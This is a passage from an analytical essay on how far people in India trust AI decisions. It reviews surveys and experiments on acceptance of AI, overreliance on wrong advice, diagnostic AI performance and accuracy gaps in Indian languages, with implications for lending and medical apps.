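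The Reserve Bank of India's rules also do much more for people who get a loan than for those who are refused one. Its conduct directions require non-bank lenders to disclose why they charge different interest rates to different groups of borrowers. But neither the fair practices code in those directions nor the digital-lending rules require lenders to explain a refusal or to test how often their AI refuses eligible people. A refused applicant has to suspect that the refusal was wrong before she can complain to the lender. If the lender rejects her complaint or doesn't reply within 30 days, she can complain to the Reserve Bank.

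## How common the trust is, and whether AI now deserves it

India's need for protections that don't rely on complaints depends partly on how many people would accept an AI's decision. To estimate this, Kapania and colleagues surveyed 459 members of an online panel. Respondents rated the acceptability of AI decisions from 1 to 5, first in general and then in three high-stakes scenarios (a diagnosis, a loan and a job application) and three low-stakes ones.

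In general, 79.2% of respondents found an AI's decision acceptable. The average was 73.8% for the high-stakes scenarios and about 84% for the others. The ten-point gap means that respondents took the stakes into account. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* overlooks this when it says the study found trust regardless of the stakes.

Women were more accepting than men, and acceptance also varied with age. The researchers found no difference by internet exposure. That counts a little against the idea that trusting AI is a mistake people make when they are new to the internet, but the survey used an online panel, so it couldn't compare internet users with people who aren't online.

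About 76% of the respondents were under 35 and 79% were graduates, so they were much younger and better educated than Indians as a whole. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that younger people and graduates worldwide are more likely to trust and accept AI. If that is also true within India, the country as a whole is less accepting of AI than these respondents were.

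### What counts as accepting

The 79.2% figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint of the scale, "moderately" acceptable. For AI decisions in general, 57.3% chose "very" or "extremely" acceptable. In the high-stakes scenarios, 53.8% did so for loans, 50.1% for diagnosis and 49.9% for hiring. With 459 respondents, none of these three figures is significantly different from half.

"Moderately" can be counted as acceptance, since it is a mild yes rather than a neutral answer. But someone who finds an AI's diagnosis moderately acceptable may still want a doctor to look at it, so they are a poor example of deference. About a fifth of the respondents gave this answer to the general question. If they are included, a large majority of the respondents would accept AI decisions, but only a little over half clearly would.

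The paper mistakenly describes 79% as an average over the six scenarios. The figure is 79.2% and comes from the general question, but the six scenarios average 79.0%, so the mistake makes no practical difference.

A more serious gap is that nobody rated a human decision-maker, so the survey can't show whether people trust AI more or less than a human. Suppose 74% of people would accept an AI's decision about a loan. If 90% would accept a bank manager's, Dietvorst and colleagues would call that algorithm aversion. If only 50% would, it would be algorithm appreciation.

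Acceptance is also just one part of AI authority. The survey didn't record what evidence its 459 respondents had or thought they needed, so nobody knows how many of them shared the interviewees' reasons.

### Comparing India with other countries

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, in a study the University of Melbourne ran with the accounting firm KPMG. According to KPMG's summary of the Indian results, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), 76% of Indians were "willing to trust AI", compared with 46% of people across all countries. The share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, so India's was high even for an emerging economy.

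Kapania and colleagues warned against comparing ratings across countries, because people in different places use rating scales differently. One person may say "very" where another with the same opinion says "moderately", and people in some places are more likely to agree with any statement in a survey.

The other answers suggest that a habit of agreeing doesn't explain the whole gap. Such a habit should also have raised Indian agreement with statements of concern about AI. But 78% of Indians were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, against 79% worldwide, and 48% thought that AI regulation was required, against 70%. This looks more like a difference of opinion than a style of answering, though style may still have had a smaller effect on the 76%.

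More than half of the Indian respondents (54%) also said they had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, so not noticing its harms probably doesn't fully explain their trust. And 73% thought current safeguards were sufficient, whereas only 43% of people worldwide thought existing laws were. That confidence in the rules seems hard to reconcile with the interviewees who saw AI as an escape from corrupt officials, though a person can think the local clerk is dishonest and still consider the national regulator competent.

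Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, plots trust in AI against the share of workers who use it intentionally. India and Nigeria rank highest on both. The Melbourne survey measured the same two things, and the chart may use its data, so it would be unwise to count the chart as a second confirmation.

### Trust as a measure of success

According to KPMG, 81% of the Indian workers in the Melbourne survey had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 73% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The figures don't show how often this happens, because a worker who did either once counts the same as one who does it daily. Skipping the check can also be reasonable, for example when AI suggests a title for a slide. But when 76% of people in India are willing to trust AI and 73% of workers there have made mistakes because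 of it, trust is poor evidence that the products work.

Kapania and colleagues gave the same warning to developers, who often treat user trust as proof of a good product. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, suggests why trust is poor proof. CNTI asked people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least weekly to demonstrate how they used them. Well over half had received inaccurate information at least once. They corrected the chatbot and kept using it, although they had little patience with errors in the news. If trust barely falls when a product makes mistakes, a company can't use it to judge how many mistakes the product makes.

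An example shows how a company could be misled. Suppose an AI adviser is right 80 times in 100, and its developer tests two designs. With the first, users accept 90% of both the right and the wrong advice. With the second, which shows when the AI is uncertain, they accept 85% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 90 | 76 |
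| Right advice rejected | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 18 | 8 |
| Total mistakes by users | 26 | 20 |

A developer who measured acceptance would choose the first design, and its users would follow wrong advice more than twice as often. To compare the designs properly, the developer has to find out which advice was wrong, and that takes more work than asking people whether they are satisfied.

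CNTI's interviewees made more effort to check answers when the stakes were high, and some confirmed legal information with government sites or law firms. They also checked when an answer contradicted what they already believed, which helps only if the belief was right. Most took the presence of cited sources as proof of accuracy and seldom opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

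People in both countries did most of these things. Many of the Indians said they used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, but two Americans had similar views. CNTI deliberately gives no counts for most of its findings, so the interviews can't show whether such views are more common in India.

### Who objects, and to what

Some educated Indians are much less accepting. Sengupta et al. ran an experiment with 192 students at two elite institutions, 108 studying technology and 84 studying law. Each student read six descriptions of a proposed AI system, including its benefits and risks, and rated it from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The researchers randomly varied whether the government or a private company provided the system.

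On average, the law students rated every system unfavourably except one that detected skin cancer. They opposed facial recognition at cash machines and metro stations, automated removal of hate speech, an AI that helped judges and one that assessed risk in bail decisions. Several cited the right to privacy. The technology students' average ratings were neutral or favourable for all but the two court systems.

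This conflicts less with the earlier survey than it may seem to. Diagnosis is the only decision covered by both surveys, and both groups of students supported using AI for it. Most of the other systems monitor people or restrict their freedom, and a person can reasonably want a machine to read her scan but not to influence whether she gets bail. The students also read about risks before answering, which may have lowered their ratings. Still, the two groups read the same descriptions and responded differently, which makes it hard to speak of a single Indian attitude to AI. The difference may come from legal training or from the kind of person who chooses law.

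Both groups tended to prefer government systems to private ones, and when the researchers combined the groups, the preference was statistically significant in five of the six cases. Students who explained their answers worried that companies would sell data or charge too much. Kapania and colleagues' interviewees had complained about officials, but they were comparing a person with a machine, while the students were comparing government and private ownership of the same machine. The students were also mostly urban and well off, and may have dealt less often with clerks who wanted a bribe.

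Direct experience can make users wary as well. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of Indian engineering students, describes an earlier survey of 480 computer science undergraduates at three Indian institutes. They used ChatGPT for coding and summaries, but most worried that its output was incorrect and that they couldn't verify it. These students were aware of this limitation, unlike an interviewee who assumes that AI is 95% accurate.

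### Do people follow wrong advice?

Researchers need to give people wrong AI advice and count how often they take it, because ratings and interviews can't establish what people do when an AI is wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with ASHAs in 2025, but they used mocked-up conversations and compared different voices of a chatbot, without a human adviser. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given ordinary Indian users wrong AI advice on a real task, let alone compared them with users elsewhere.

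The closest comparison of behaviour is a writing study, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote short essays, some with an AI that suggested how to continue. The Indians accepted more of the suggestions than the Americans did, and AI wrote a larger share of their essays. But it improved their efficiency less, and the suggestions made their style more like American writing.

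The paper treats greater trust in AI as a cultural characteristic that helps explain this. That is possible, but people writing in a second language might accept more suggestions without trusting AI any more than native speakers do. Also, a suggested phrase isn't right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is. The experiment does show that the people who relied on the AI most didn't benefit the most from it.

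Experiments elsewhere show that well-trained people also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

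These radiologists had seen the system succeed ten times in a row, so they had some evidence for their trust, though it was misleading. That makes them an example of overreliance, but not a clear example of AI authority. The loan applicants in the Indian interviews hadn't seen even ten correct decisions.

Lay people do no better. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, but almost none did once they had access to AI advice. The advice was usually wrong, and they became less accurate but more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them ask the AI less often and answer better, though they still admitted ignorance much less than people without AI. Following wrong advice would therefore not by itself set Indian users apart, and it is unknown whether they do it more than others.

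### Has AI caught up with the trust?

Trust in AI was easier to call excessive in 2022, when Kapania and colleagues pointed out that most deployed systems struggled to reach the 95% accuracy that interviewees usually guessed. AI has improved much since then, and in medicine it now outperforms doctors at some of their hardest tasks.

According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. Both the system and the doctors had to ask questions and order tests in each case. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

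A patient has good reason to trust a system like this more than a general practitioner. The guess of 95% could still be right despite the 83% result, because the journal publishes unusually difficult cases, and a system that solves most of them should do better on common illnesses. The interviewees' beliefs may describe the AI of 2026 more accurately than the AI they were asked about.

But they made their guess before any of these results existed. If the best systems now deserve that much confidence, the belief has become more accurate, though people still hold it for the same reasons.

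Microsoft's result also doesn't show how a particular product performs for a patient in India. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned; the hospital is in Boston. Park (2026), in a Korean news report, points out that the 304 journal cases would normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, who were not part of the comparison. That objection matters less for a villager who would otherwise see no doctor than for a patient at a large city hospital.

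An app on that villager's phone may use an older or cheaper model than the one Microsoft tested. It may be unable to order a blood test, and it has to work from whatever the villager thinks to mention. How often its warnings are correct also depends on who uses it. Suppose an ECG app detects 90% of heart attacks and raises a false alarm for 10% of people who aren't having one. In an emergency ward where 30% of the patients tested are having a heart attack, 79% of its alarms are correct. If people use the same app at home and only 2% of them are having a heart attack, about 16% of its alarms are correct, so a villager who relied on the ward's figure would be badly misinformed.

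### The same AI in Hindi and Tamil

Many Indian users also ask questions in languages other than English, and recent tests show that accuracy can vary by language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the news for 14 days, and all six were least accurate in Hindi. Together they made 31 errors a day on the Hindi questions, about twice as many as for any other region. They were about as accurate in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish as in English.

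The paper mostly attributes the errors to how the chatbots find Hindi sources on the web, since the models write fluent Hindi and reason well in it. The errors therefore came in good prose, without the clumsy Hindi that might have warned users to be careful.

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gap on science and mathematics questions with images. The models were 9.8 to 24.9 percentage points less accurate in six Indian languages than in English, where they scored only 42 to 65%. The model that came first in English came fourth on average in the Indian languages. One small model, Aya-Vision-8B, was right 33.6% of the time in Hindi but at most 14.9% in the three South Indian languages, though it still answered in the correct script and rarely refused. These models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, but a cheap app could well run on one.

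AI models don't always do worse in Indian languages than in English. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Google's Gemma4 31B scored higher in Hindi (66.9%) than in English (62.2%), though lower in Tamil (56.9%). Sarvam 30B, a model of similar size with training aimed at Indian languages, scored 48.7% in English and 33.2% in Tamil. A Tamil speaker who reasonably chose Sarvam for that training would have got far more wrong answers than one who chose Gemma.

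None of these tests measured medical advice to real patients, and none covered lending. A lender's model predicts repayment from the data the lender holds on its applicants, so a chatbot's success with difficult diagnoses is no evidence of how accurate that model is. In 2026, an applicant still needs the lender's own figures to know how often its app refuses people who would have repaid.
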